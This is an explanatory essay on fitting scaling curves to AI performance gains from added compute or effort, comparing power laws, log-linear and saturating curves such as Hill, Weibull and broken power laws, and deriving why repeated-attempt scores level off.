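# Saturating curves and power laws for AI capability gains from added compute or effort

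## Compute, scores and what a power law claims

An AI system's measured performance usually rises when developers give it more computing power, working time or attempts at a problem. A scaling curve is a formula that researchers fit to that rise. They use it mostly to predict, from scores at several input sizes, how much performance would improve with ten or a hundred times more input. The prediction depends heavily on the formula they pick. Some formulas rise without limit, while others, called saturating curves, level off at a ceiling. Several of the formulas that people call power laws also have a ceiling, which causes much of the confusion in this subject.

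The input can be anything the developers add. The most familiar is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a system. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers) or in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay on how weakly AI performance responds to added resources, puts the training of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 at 4×10²¹ FLOP, GPT-3 at 3×10²³ and GPT-4 at 2×10²⁵. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the model before.

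FLOP and GPU-hours are not quite interchangeable, because an idle chip uses up hours without calculating anything. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a language model attempts problems and the successful attempts become more likely. The model improved faster per GPU-hour with one software set-up than with another, and they attribute part of the difference to less idle time, which a FLOP count would not show.

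Effort is input used after training: working time, repeated attempts at one question, reasoning tokens (pieces of text a model writes for itself before it answers) or several agents working in parallel. Unlike more training compute, more effort improves a model's results without changing the model. Researchers fit the same formulas to both.

Performance is measured either by loss, where lower is better, or by benchmark score, where higher is better. Loss is a penalty for bad predictions. A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, and the penalty is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Human text is not fully predictable (after "she opened the door and saw", thousands of continuations make sense), so the loss has a floor above zero even for a perfect predictor. A benchmark score counts successes, such as the share of mathematics problems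 that a model solves. It cannot pass 100%, and the practical ceiling may be well below that if the answer key contains mistakes or the training method stops producing gains. In the longest run of Khatri and colleagues, a model with 8 billion parameters levelled off near 65% on problems held back from training.

### Three curves under one name

The pure power law is gain = a·x^b, where x is the input. Doubling the input multiplies the gain by 2^b, however large the gain already is. When b is between 0 and 1, returns diminish but never reach zero. Ramez Naam, a futurist who wrote a 2026 essay on running many AI agents in parallel, calculates that doubling the output takes four times the input at an exponent of 0.5, 32 times at 0.2 and 1,024 times at 0.1. A forecaster who knows that gains follow a power law therefore knows very little without the exponent.

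A power law with a ceiling is score = A − D/x^B, where A is the ceiling and x is the input. The gap between the score and the ceiling follows a power law, so doubling the input divides the gap by 2^B. For loss, which falls as compute grows, researchers use a floor plus a term that shrinks as a power of compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a paper on training methods, gives this as the standard form in "Chinchilla-style" analyses, named after an influential 2022 study of how to divide training compute between model size and data.

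The log-linear curve is score = a + b·ln x, so every tenfold increase in the input x adds the same number of points. It has no ceiling either, but in the long run it climbs more slowly than any pure power law. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent example from Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, where training scores rose log-linearly with the number of reinforcement learning steps.

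A made-up example shows how far the three curves can diverge. Suppose the starting score is zero, so gain equals score, and all three curves pass through 20 points at one unit of input and 40 points at ten. The curve in the last column has a ceiling of 80.

| Input | Pure power law | Log-linear curve | Power law with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3.2 | 28 | 30 | 31 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
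| 100 | 80 | 60 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 160 | 80 | 62 |
| 10,000 | 320 | 100 | 68 |

Between 1 and 10, the curves are always less than three points apart, a gap that ordinary benchmark noise could hide. At 100, the highest and lowest curves are 27 points apart. If the score is a percentage, the pure power law has passed 100% by the time compute reaches 1,000, and the log-linear curve passes it just after 10,000. Neither can therefore describe a percentage score over the full range, though each can still fit part of the rise well.

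### Reading the axes

On ordinary linear axes all three curves rise steeply and then flatten, and the eye can't reliably sort them. Researchers therefore stretch the axes.

A semi-log plot has an ordinary score axis and a logarithmic input axis, on which each tenfold increase takes up the same width. The log-linear curve appears as a straight line on this plot. The pure power law bends upwards (in the table it gains 20, then 40, then 80 points per tenfold step), and the power law with a ceiling bends downwards (20, 13, 9, 6). Forethought applies this to a well-known chart from OpenAI's 2024 release of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The chart shows accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rising in a straight line against compute, both in training and at the time of answering. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, this apparently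 steady progress required multiplying compute by the same factor for each equal gain in accuracy.

On a log-log plot, where both axes are logarithmic, a pure power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. The line's apparent steepness can mislead, because automatic cropping makes any power law run from one corner of the frame to the opposite one. Forethought gives the example of OpenAI's 2020 study of language-model loss, whose plots look like this. The axis values show that loss halves, from 6 to 3, while compute grows a millionfold. The exponent is 0.050, or one twentieth, so halving the loss takes twenty doublings of compute, and 2²⁰ is about a million.

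In that example, whether the curve levels off also depends on the choice of measure. A loss that falls as a pure power of compute approaches zero. Forethought measures accuracy as one divided by the loss, and this measure grows without limit on the same data.

A power law with a ceiling is not straight on log-log axes. To see the power law, one has to plot the gap between the score and the ceiling. In the table, the gaps are 60, 40, 27, 18 and 12, each about two-thirds of the last. This works only if the ceiling is known. Guessing 100 instead of 80 would give gaps of 80, 69 and 60 at the first three inputs, which also look like a straight line on a log-log plot.

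Forethought notes that the Chinchilla study's curve of loss against compute is not quite straight on log-log axes, and concludes that the scaling is even worse than a power law. That is fair for total loss. But a power law with a floor bends in the same way, because the irreducible part makes up a growing share of the loss as compute increases. The reducible part could still follow a power law.

### Two questions in one

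A power law with a ceiling already saturates, so power laws and saturation are not mutually exclusive. Naam ranks the possible curves with linear returns near the top, followed by power laws, then logarithmic returns, and finally "sub-logarithmic" curves, where each successive tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Despite its name, a power law with a ceiling belongs in this last group.

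A forecaster has to settle whether there is a ceiling within reach of the inputs that anyone will pay for, and how the curve approaches it. A ceiling can exist but be far off. In the table, halving the remaining gap takes about 51 times the input, so the score is still 12 points short after ten thousand units. Other saturating curves close the gap with much less input.

Papers use the word "saturation" for two different things. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* uses "saturation level" for the constant floor in a loss curve. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers training with limited data, starts from a power law plus a constant and uses "saturation" only for what other researchers have added to it, such as a term that makes repeated training data less and less useful.

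It is sometimes easy to tell whether a ceiling is within reach. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark that tracks how AI agents improve as they work in an environment over time, compares several candidate curves. The one with no saturating term fits by far the worst, because many of the tasks reach a ceiling within the time allowed. But the S-shaped candidates fit almost equally well, so the data don't establish which curve scores follow as they approach the ceiling. *EdgeBench* chooses one based on an argument about mechanism.

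Khatri and colleagues compared a power law with a ceiling against a sigmoid, which also has a ceiling and looks like an S when the input axis is logarithmic. Their appendix shows algebraically that the two formulas become practically the same far above the midpoint. At small inputs, the sigmoid rises slowly, while the power law falls towards minus infinity as the input shrinks. Assuming the wrong shape can evidently give the wrong ceiling. Fitted to scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 100% for a run that levelled off near 65%. Dropping the data below 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that estimate to 74%, while the sigmoid gave 64.5% both times. The search for the sigmoid considered only ceilings from 45% to 80%, so it could not have returned 100%, but 64.5% is well inside that range, so the limits probably did not produce it.

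### Where "half-saturation" comes from

The vocabulary for these curves comes from biochemistry. In 1904 Christian Bohr plotted the amount of oxygen taken up by haemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in blood, against oxygen pressure and got an S-shaped curve. In 1910 A. V. Hill proposed an equation for it. According to *Cooperative Binding* (Stefan and Le Novère, 2013), Hill supposed that haemoglobin molecules clump together and that each binds one oxygen molecule. The exponent in his equation, now called the Hill coefficient, determines how steep the curve is.

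Three years later, Leonor Michaelis and Maud Menten studied invertase, an enzyme that splits cane sugar. In *The kinetics of invertase activity* (1913), they assumed that the reaction rate is proportional to the amount of enzyme with sugar bound to it. If we ignore the reaction's products, which also bind, the occupied fraction of the enzyme is S/(S + k), where S is the sugar concentration and k is a constant. The rate has a ceiling because the amount of enzyme is limited, and once all of it is occupied, more sugar cannot speed up the reaction. When S equals k, half the enzyme is occupied and the reaction runs at half its top speed. So k is the half-saturation point, the input at which a curve has covered half the distance from its start to its ceiling. Levelling off is gradual, and this point does not mark where it begins or ends, though the label is easily misread that way. On the Michaelis–Menten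 curve, ten times the half-saturation input still brings only 91% of the maximum.

Michaelis and Menten found k by a method that will be familiar to anyone who fits scaling curves. Johnson and Goody (2011), in *The Original Michaelis Constant*, describe how they plotted the reaction rate against the logarithm of the sugar concentration without knowing the maximum rate. According to the theory, the curve's slope at half the maximum rate is 0.576 when the maximum is set to 1. They rescaled the plot until the slope matched, then read off the concentration at half the maximum rate. They could do this because they trusted the formula. They could also add plenty of sugar. Their published time courses go up to 333 millimolar, 20 times the half-saturation concentration, where the formula puts the rate at 95% of its maximum.

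AI forecasters have borrowed the equations, but they have nothing as well established as a fixed stock of enzyme to justify them. G. S. Adair later found that even haemoglobin, which has four binding sites, does not follow Hill's equation exactly. According to *A New Model of Hemoglobin Oxygenation*, the equation describes oxygen uptake correctly only from about 20–30% to 70–80% of saturation. It fails near the top of the curve, the part forecasters most want to know about.

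### Why the choice of curve matters

Cheng and colleagues tested on a small scale how well curves fitted to early training scores predict later ones. They trained two versions of one language model by reinforcement learning, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics and programming, and fitted a log-linear curve and a sigmoid to the scores from the first 200 steps. Over that range the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable, and both explained more than 99% of the variation on average. The team then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. Which curve better predicted the later scores depended on the training data. Scores from the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while those from the mixed run flattened, so the log-linear predictions were increasingly too high.

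Naam extrapolates much further than a doubling of compute. He compares curves at 100 parallel agents and at a billion, because some arguments about self-improving AI rest on very large populations of AI researchers. That multiplies the input by ten million. If gains are proportional to the number of agents, they also grow ten-million-fold. Under a pure power law, they grow 25-fold with an exponent of 0.2 and fivefold with an exponent of 0.1. On a log-linear curve that starts from no gain at one agent, they grow 4.5-fold, and on a curve already near its ceiling they barely grow. Naam would like more data on large teams. He cites OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which used around 10,000 agents at once. A billion is 100,000 times that number.

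## The saturating curves and their half-saturation points

The saturating curves that researchers fit to AI scores have the form score = y0 + (A − y0)·F(x), where y0 is the starting score and A is the ceiling. F(x) is the fraction of the available gain, A − y0, that the system has made at input x. It rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at the half-saturation point K. The curves differ only in the formula for F. The same form works for loss, except that A is a floor and the gain is a reduction.

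Two curves with the same starting value, ceiling and half-saturation point can still differ tenfold in the input needed to gain the last few points below the ceiling.

### The hyperbola and the Hill curve

The Michaelis–Menten hyperbola from enzyme chemistry is F = x/(K + x). When x is much smaller than K, the gain is about (A − y0)·x/K, so doubling the input doubles the gain. When x is much larger than K, the remaining gap is about (A − y0)·K/x, so doubling the input halves the gap. Psychologists have fitted hyperbolas to human learning for a century. *Seer* (2026), a paper on fitting learning curves, recounts that in 1919 Thurstone compared 40 curve shapes on data from people learning to type and found that the hyperbola fitted best. Mazur and Hastie reached the same conclusion in 1978 with a word-recall task, after 75 years of argument over whether learning curves are hyperbolic or exponential.

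The Hill curve, F = x^h/(K^h + x^h), adds a steepness h to the hyperbola, which is the case where h is 1. K remains the half-saturation point at any steepness, because x = K makes the two terms in the denominator equal. When x is a tenth of K, the system has made 24% of its gain if h is 0.5, 9% if h is 1 and 1% if h is 2. When x is ten times K, the figures are 76%, 91% and 99%. On ordinary axes, a curve with h above 1 starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens, while a curve with h at 1 or below is steepest at the start.

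Khatri and colleagues treat a larger steepness as a sign of greater efficiency. This is correct above the half-saturation point K, but below K the steeper of two otherwise identical curves is lower.

Dividing the top and bottom of the Hill formula by x^h turns it into 1/(1 + (K/x)^h), which is how both Khatri and colleagues and *EdgeBench* write it. Since K/x is the same as e^(−(ln x − ln K)), we get

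F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−h(ln x − ln K))).

This is the ordinary logistic function of ln x, with midpoint ln K and growth rate h, so a "Hill curve" in pharmacology and a "log-sigmoid" in an AI paper are the same curve. A logistic in x itself, such as one fitted to scores against calendar dates, is a different curve. Its gap to the ceiling eventually shrinks by a fixed fraction per unit of input, which is much faster than any power law.

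Another rearrangement gives F/(1 − F) = (x/K)^h. The left side is the gain already made divided by the gain still to come. Each doubling of the input multiplies this ratio by 2^h.

### A power law at each end

Far below K, x^h is tiny next to K^h, so we can drop it from the denominator. The gain is then approximately (A − y0)·(x/K)^h, a pure power law with exponent h. Far above K, we can do the same with the gap, which is exactly (A − y0)/(1 + (x/K)^h). Dropping the 1 leaves (A − y0)·(K/x)^h, so

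score ≈ A − D/x^h, with D = (A − y0)·K^h.

This is the power law with a ceiling, and its exponent B is the same h.

A hyperbola with 60 points to gain and K at 100 shows how good the approximations are. At an input of 1, the true gain is 0.594 points and the pure power law gives 0.6. At 10, they are 5.5 and 6. At 100, the true gain is only 30 points but the power law gives 60, and at 1,000 the true gain is 55 but the power law gives 600. Well above K, the approximation for the gap to the ceiling has matching errors. At 1,000, the true gap is 5.5 points and the approximate one is 6, and at 10,000 they are 0.594 and 0.6.

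Around K, the Hill curve resembles the log-linear curve from the earlier comparison. Its slope there is h/4 of the total gain per unit of ln x, or 0.576·h per tenfold increase in input. With h = 1, this is the 0.576 that Michaelis and Menten matched on their plots. Between 27% and 73% of the gain, the straight line through the midpoint with this slope differs from the curve by at most 2% of the total gain. For the hyperbola, that stretch covers a sevenfold range of inputs. As the measured inputs increase, the same Hill curve can therefore look like a pure power law, then a log-linear curve, then a power law with a ceiling.

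The formula also uses a single number, h, to set both how fast the gain grows at the start and how fast the gap closes at the end. There is no obvious reason for the two to be linked this way in real systems, and several of the alternatives relax this restriction.

### Other routes to a ceiling

*EdgeBench* compares the Hill curve with the Weibull, log-probit and log-Gompertz curves, which are also S-shaped. The saturating exponential is a special case of the Weibull curve. In the table, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of the area under a bell curve to the left of a given value.

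| Curve | F(x) | Half-saturation point | Gain at small inputs | Gap at large inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | x/(K + x) | K | proportional to x | proportional to 1/x |
| Hill | x^h/(K^h + x^h) | K | proportional to x^h | proportional to 1/x^h |
| Saturating exponential | 1 − e^(−cx) | (ln 2)/c | proportional to x | proportional to e^(−cx) |
| Weibull | 1 − e^(−(x/λ)^β) | λ(ln 2)^(1/β) | proportional to x^β | proportional to e^(−(x/λ)^β) |
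| Log-probit | Φ((ln x − μ)/σ) | e^μ | below any power law | below any power law |
| Log-Gompertz | e^(−(m/x)^g) | m/(ln 2)^(1/g) | below any power law | proportional to 1/x^g |

On a saturating exponential, every additional K of input halves the remaining gap to the ceiling. The system has made 50% of its total gain after one K, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. On a power law with a ceiling, each halving takes more input than the last.

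The Weibull curve raises x to a power β inside the exponential, and is also called a stretched exponential when β is below 1. It starts like a pure power law with exponent β but eventually closes the gap to its ceiling faster than any power law. When x equals the scale parameter λ, the curve has covered 63% of the gain, whatever β is. The half-saturation point is therefore below λ, at 0.48λ when β is 0.5 and 0.83λ when β is 2.

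Like the Hill curve, the log-probit curve is symmetric around its midpoint on a logarithmic input axis, but it flattens out sooner at both ends. It would describe a benchmark exactly if each problem were solved above its own threshold input and the logarithms of those thresholds were normally distributed. μ is the logarithm of K, and a larger σ spreads the rise over a wider range of inputs.

On a logarithmic axis, the log-Gompertz curve is the Weibull curve rotated 180 degrees, so it is lopsided, with an almost flat start and a long power-law tail. It reaches 37% of the total gain at x = m. A forecaster using the Weibull curve would therefore expect a late but fairly quick arrival at the ceiling, while one using the log-Gompertz curve would expect a very slow one.

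### What the last points cost

For the Hill curve, the input that reaches a share p of the gain is K·(p/(1 − p))^(1/h). Reaching 90% of the gain takes 9^(1/h) times the half-saturation input K, and reaching 99% takes 99^(1/h) times K.

| Curve | Input for 90% of the gain | Input for 99% of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hill, h = 1 (hyperbola) | 9 K | 99 K |
| Log-Gompertz, g = 1 | 6.6 K | 69 K |
| Weibull, β = 0.5 | 11 K | 44 K |
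| Hill, h = 1.39 | 4.9 K | 27 K |
| Hill, h = 1.7 | 3.6 K | 15 K |
| Log-probit, σ = 1.15 | 4.4 K | 15 K |
| Saturating exponential | 3.3 K | 6.6 K |

Khatri and colleagues fitted the steepness of 1.7 to their longest run. If K were 1,000 GPU-hours, reaching 99% of the gain would take 99,000 GPU-hours on the hyperbola and 6,600 on the saturating exponential. Someone who knew only the ceiling and K could therefore misjudge the compute needed by a factor of 15.

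Even with the steepness, the half-saturation point K doesn't determine how much input is needed to get close to the ceiling. I chose four of the rows so that their curves have the same start, ceiling, midpoint and slope at the midpoint on a logarithmic axis: log-Gompertz with g = 1, Hill with h = 1.39, log-probit with σ = 1.15 and the saturating exponential. These curves differ almost only in the tail, where the input needed for 99% of the gain ranges from 6.6 to 69 times K.

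Navabi and Takoudis (2026), in *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves*, point out that even when the formula is right, no method can precisely determine the input that reaches 95% of the ceiling, because the curve is nearly flat there. On the hyperbola that input is 19 K. An error of one percentage point in the measured share of the gain can move the estimate to as little as 16 K or as much as 24 K, while the same error at the midpoint moves K by only 4%. Navabi and Takoudis therefore report a recommended input together with the probability that it falls short. Their method assumes no formula and builds the curve from small upward steps, but it requires a measurement at an input large enough to show the plateau, which a forecaster trying to predict the plateau doesn't have.

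### The broken power law

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible family, which they borrowed from astrophysics. They write it for any performance measure y:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ).

The symbol ∏ multiplies the bracketed factors, one for each "break". The constant a is the limit that y approaches. Plotted on log-log axes, the distance between y and a forms a chain of nearly straight segments joined by smooth bends. The first segment has slope −c₀. Each dᵢ is the input where a bend occurs, cᵢ is the change in slope there, and fᵢ sets how gradual the bend is. With no breaks, the formula reduces to a power law plus a constant.

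Many tasks begin with a flat stretch in which the model is only guessing. Caballero and colleagues handle this by setting c₀ to zero and b to the guessing score minus a. With a single break, the formula becomes

y = a + b·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−cf),

which is a saturating curve that runs from the guessing score to a. Its early gain grows as x^(1/f) and its late gap shrinks as 1/x^c, so the two ends no longer share an exponent. If c·f equals 1, they do share one, and the formula is exactly a Hill curve with K = d and h = c. In general, the half-saturation point is d·(2^(1/(cf)) − 1)^f. With c and f both at 0.5, it lies at 3.9 times d, so the location of the break is not a substitute for K.

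An older formula, proposed by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues in 2022, separates the two ends of the curve differently. In it, the remaining gap divided by a power of the gain so far follows a power law in the input. If the exponent on the gain is 1, this is again the Hill curve. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes this exponent as controlling how long the curve stays near its initial performance.

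Caballero and colleagues tested their formula by fitting it to results from smaller training sets and predicting results from larger ones. Of the five formulas compared, theirs had the lowest error on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. The next-best formulas had the lowest error on 14% and 10%, respectively. Alabdulmohsin's formula, which includes the Hill curve as a special case, was one of the other four. This is good evidence that the extra flexibility helps on those tasks, though there were only 20 language tasks, and Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can fit any smooth curve with enough segments.

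The fit can't predict a sharp break beyond the data. When a model learned four-digit addition, performance turned sharply upwards at around 415 training examples, and the fit predicted the rest of the curve only once it included results from training sets of at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, the fit needed points up to 415. An apparent ceiling might therefore be a flat segment before another rise, and scores from that segment alone would not reveal the rise.

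*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* uses "broken power law" in a second sense, for a floor plus the sum of two power laws, a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f), where C is compute. The term that shrinks more slowly dominates the sum as compute grows, so the approach to the floor can only become more gradual on log-log axes. With the formula of Caballero and colleagues, it can also become steeper.

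### Misreading the half-saturation point

K is the input that produces half of the *gain*, which is often different from half of the score. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and follows a hyperbola with K at 10. It reaches 40%, halfway between the start and the ceiling, at an input of 10. It reaches 30%, half of the ceiling, at an input of 3.3, and answers half the questions correctly at an input of 30. Any of these three inputs could loosely be called "the half-way point". Khatri and colleagues measure the gain from the starting score. The *EdgeBench* curve starts from zero, so half of its gain is also half of its ceiling.

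Pharmacologists make this distinction for the EC50, the concentration of a drug that produces a half-maximal effect. *On-target inhibition of Cryptosporidium parvum by nitazoxanide (NTZ) and paclitaxel (PTX)*, a study of drugs against a parasite, separates the "absolute" EC50, which achieves 50% inhibition, from the "relative" EC50, which achieves half of the drug's plateau. K is the relative kind. The absolute kind may not exist, because a model with a ceiling of 45% never gets half the questions right.

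Papers also define their symbols differently. In the parasite study, Emax is the upper plateau. *Novel regulatory mechanism of serine biosynthesis associated with 3-phosphoglycerate dehydrogenase*, a study of a plant enzyme, adds a term with Emax to a baseline, so the plateau is the baseline plus Emax. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of how performance changes with the number of training examples n, gives the Hill curve as (ab + cn^d)/(b + n^d), where a is the starting score, c is the ceiling, and b is K^h rather than K. If b is 100 and the steepness d is 2, the half-saturation point is 10.

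K is also measured in the units of the input. If new chips do the same calculations twice as fast, K halves in GPU-hours but stays the same in FLOP, with no change in how the model learns. When two measures of input are not proportional, the steepness also depends on which one is used. For example, compute grows as the square of model size when developers increase the training data in proportion to the model, so a Hill curve with steepness 2 in model size has steepness 1 in compute.

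What a researcher leaves out of the input, x, matters just as much. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model, which was 3.75% of the compute for the model's initial training. Doubling the reinforcement learning compute would double x if x counts only that stage, but would raise x by less than 4% if it counts both stages. A Hill curve in one of these measures is not a Hill curve in the other.

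The power law with a ceiling, A − D/x^B, has no half-saturation point unless one chooses a starting score, because the curve falls without limit as the input approaches zero. The half-saturation point then depends on that choice. For the made-up curve with a ceiling of 80 in the earlier comparison, a starting score of 0 gives a halfway score of 40, which the curve reaches at an input of 10. With a starting score of 20, the halfway score is 50, and the curve reaches it at an input of about 51.

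The relation D = (A − y0)·K^h gives the K of a Hill curve whose tail matches the power law, which is not the power law's own half-saturation point. At that K, the power law has only just reached the starting score, y0. For the same curve with a start of 0, the relation gives 0.2, whereas the half-saturation point is 10. Adding a constant to the input, A − D/(x + d)^B, avoids the problem because it gives the curve a definite start at x = 0 and a half-saturation point at d·(2^(1/B) − 1).

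Finally, a fitting program can return a K far beyond the largest measured input. In chemistry, *Structure-Affinity Correlations and Separable Optical Activity in Carbon Nanotube Protein Coronas* sensibly reports a half-maximal concentration as a number only if it falls within the tested range, and otherwise gives a lower bound.

### Lowering K or raising the ceiling

An improvement in method can lower K, raise A or do both. Pharmacologists measure the two separately. *Drug Combinations*, a review of mathematical models, uses EC50 for a drug's potency and Emax for its maximum response. A potent drug can have a low maximum. *A single unified model for fitting simple to complex receptor response data* simulates three drugs with half-maximal concentrations of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ and maximum responses of 100%, 90% and 60%. On these hyperbolas, the third drug has a larger effect than the first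 at concentrations below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and a smaller effect above that.

The same happens with AI training methods. Suppose a method's score follows a hyperbola that starts at 0, with a ceiling of 60 and a K of 10. One improvement halves K to 5, and another raises the ceiling to 70. At an input of 10, the original method scores 30, the one with the lower K scores 40, and the one with the higher ceiling scores 35. The two improved methods score the same at an input of 25. At 1,000, the lower K adds only 0.3 points to the original score, while the higher ceiling adds almost 10.

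Halving K has the same effect as doubling the input, so it halves the compute needed to reach any given score, but the gain in points shrinks toward zero near the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues advise developers to raise the ceiling first and improve efficiency afterwards. This suits a developer who will train well past the point where the curves cross. In the example, the lower K is the better choice for a budget of 15 units.

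Comparing K across methods with different ceilings can also rank them wrongly, because each K refers to half of a different gain. A method with a ceiling of 80 and a K of 12 reaches half-saturation later than one with a ceiling of 60 and a K of 10, yet it scores higher at every input. In the fits of Khatri and colleagues, larger training batches raised both the ceiling and K. It is fairer to compare how much input each method needs for the same score, which on a Hill curve is K·((score − y0)/(A − score))^(1/h). In the example with two improvements, a score of 55 takes 110 units with the original method, 55 units with the lower K and 37 units with the higher ceiling. A score of 65 takes 130 units with the higher ceiling and is impossible with a ceiling of 60, however low K is.

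## Why gains level off, and why averages can look like power laws

A curve can fit a set of scores well without explaining why they level off. When the input is repeated attempts at the same tasks, both the curve and the reason it levels off follow from probability theory.

Suppose a system solves a task with chance p on each try, and the tries are independent. All of k tries fail with chance (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

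1 − (1 − p)^k.

This is a saturating exponential with a ceiling of 100% and c = −ln(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small. If p is 1%, the chance of success reaches 50% after 69 tries, 90% after 230 and 99% after 459. Returns diminish, even though every try has the same chance of success, because a second success on the same task adds nothing.

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, and an average of different exponentials is not an exponential. If three tasks have success rates per try (p) of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the expected share solved is 25% within 10 tries, 58% within 100 and 88% within 1,000. Each tenfold increase in tries adds about 30 points, so the average looks log-linear over this range, although none of the individual tasks follows a log-linear curve. The easy task supplies most of the early gains and the hard one most of the late ones. By 10,000 tries the expected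 share is above 99.99%, so the log-linear pattern no longer holds.

### From a spread of difficulty to a hyperbola

For a large benchmark, it is easier to replace the list of tasks with a distribution of their success probabilities, p. The Beta distribution is a convenient choice. It covers values between 0 and 1, with density proportional to p^(a−1)·(1 − p)^(b−1) and mean a/(a + b). The smaller a is, the more tasks have p close to zero.

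When a is 1, the density is b(1 − p)^(b−1), and the average chance that k tries all fail is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k · b(1 − p)^(b−1) dp = b/(k + b).

The average share of tasks solved is therefore k/(k + b). This is exactly the Michaelis–Menten hyperbola, with its half-saturation point at b.

With b at 99, the average p is 1%. The system solves half the tasks within 99 tries and 91% within 1,000. On a single task with p at 1%, its chance of success within 1,000 tries would be 99.996%. The system needs 9,801 tries per task to solve 99% of the tasks, but only 459 to have a 99% chance of solving the single task.

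The average falls behind because the easy tasks get solved first. Among tasks still unsolved after k tries, the average p is 1/(1 + b + k), which in this example falls from 1% at the start to 0.09% after 1,000 tries. Each new try solves a smaller share of the remaining tasks, though the chance of solving any one of them hasn't changed.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI with a small budget, gives the exact result for any Beta distribution. The gap to 100% after k tries is the product of the fractions (b + i)/(a + b + i) for i from 0 to k − 1. When a is 1, the product simplifies to b/(k + b). For any a, the gap shrinks as k^(−a) when k is large, so the average approaches its ceiling as a power law.

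| Distribution of p, mean 1% | Solved in 100 tries | Solved in 1,000 tries | Solved in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks at 1% | 63% | 99.996% | 100% |
| Beta(2, 198) | 56% | 97% | 99.96% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Beta(0.5, 49.5) | 43% | 78% | 93% |

All four rows have the same score on the first try, so a forecaster can infer very little from that score about what 10,000 tries would achieve.

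The exponent depends only on the hardest tasks. After k tries, the system has almost certainly solved any task with p well above 1/k, so the remaining gap comes from tasks with p around 1/k or lower. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if the density near zero is c·p^(a−1), substituting z = pk gives a gap of about c·Γ(a)·k^(−a) for large k, where Γ(a) is a constant that depends on a. The distribution doesn't have to be a Beta, and its shape away from zero makes no difference. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) also proves that the gap closes faster than any power law when a benchmark has hardly any tasks near zero, with the density there falling off as fast as e^(−c/p^α) for positive c and α.

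A narrow spread of difficulty has little effect. If p averages 1% and typically varies by only a tenth of that, as in Beta(100, 9900), the average success rate after 1,000 tries is 99.993%, almost the same as for a single task. The power law also cannot last forever on a real benchmark, because the number of tasks is finite. Once k is far beyond 1/p for the solvable task with the lowest p, the gap shrinks exponentially.

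Working time behaves the same way if the system has a constant chance of finding the solution in each minute. Suppose the success rate varies between tasks according to a gamma distribution, the counterpart of the Beta for quantities with no upper limit. The average gap after time x is then (d/(x + d))^a, where a is the distribution's shape and d sets its scale. This is the power law with a ceiling and a constant added to the input. When a is 1, it is again the hyperbola.

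When tries are independent, each task's curve rises fastest at the first try, so the average does too. A Hill curve with steepness above 1 starts slowly and then accelerates, so it needs another explanation, such as progress that carries over from one try to the next. *EdgeBench* builds its theory on a graph of connected tasks instead of independent tries.

### Ten thousand tries per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how the share of problems a language model solves grows with repeated attempts. They drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if any of them was correct. They call this share coverage, and many other papers call it pass@k. On competitive programming problems, the coverage of Google's small Gemma-2B model rose from 0.02% with one try to 7.1% with 10,000. An even smaller model, Pythia-160M,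 went from 0.27% to 57% on mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one try to 56% with 250. The best single-try result from any system at the time was 43%.

Brown and colleagues fitted these curves with what they call an exponentiated power law, coverage = e^(−a·k^(−b)), with a and b positive. This formula is the log-Gompertz curve in different notation, and it has a ceiling of 100%. Near the ceiling, −ln(coverage) is almost equal to the remaining gap, so the gap shrinks approximately as a power law in k. The formula fitted most models and tasks well, but not Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal mathematical proofs.

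The formula is a convenient approximation over the measured range, but it can't be exactly right for independent tries. With b at 0.5, the gain from each added try grows until coverage reaches 5%, which never happens with an average of 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Models from the same family had curves of similar shape on a logarithmic axis, shifted sideways, so a better model had a lower half-saturation point and about the same steepness. We would expect this if moving to the better model multiplied every small p by the same factor.

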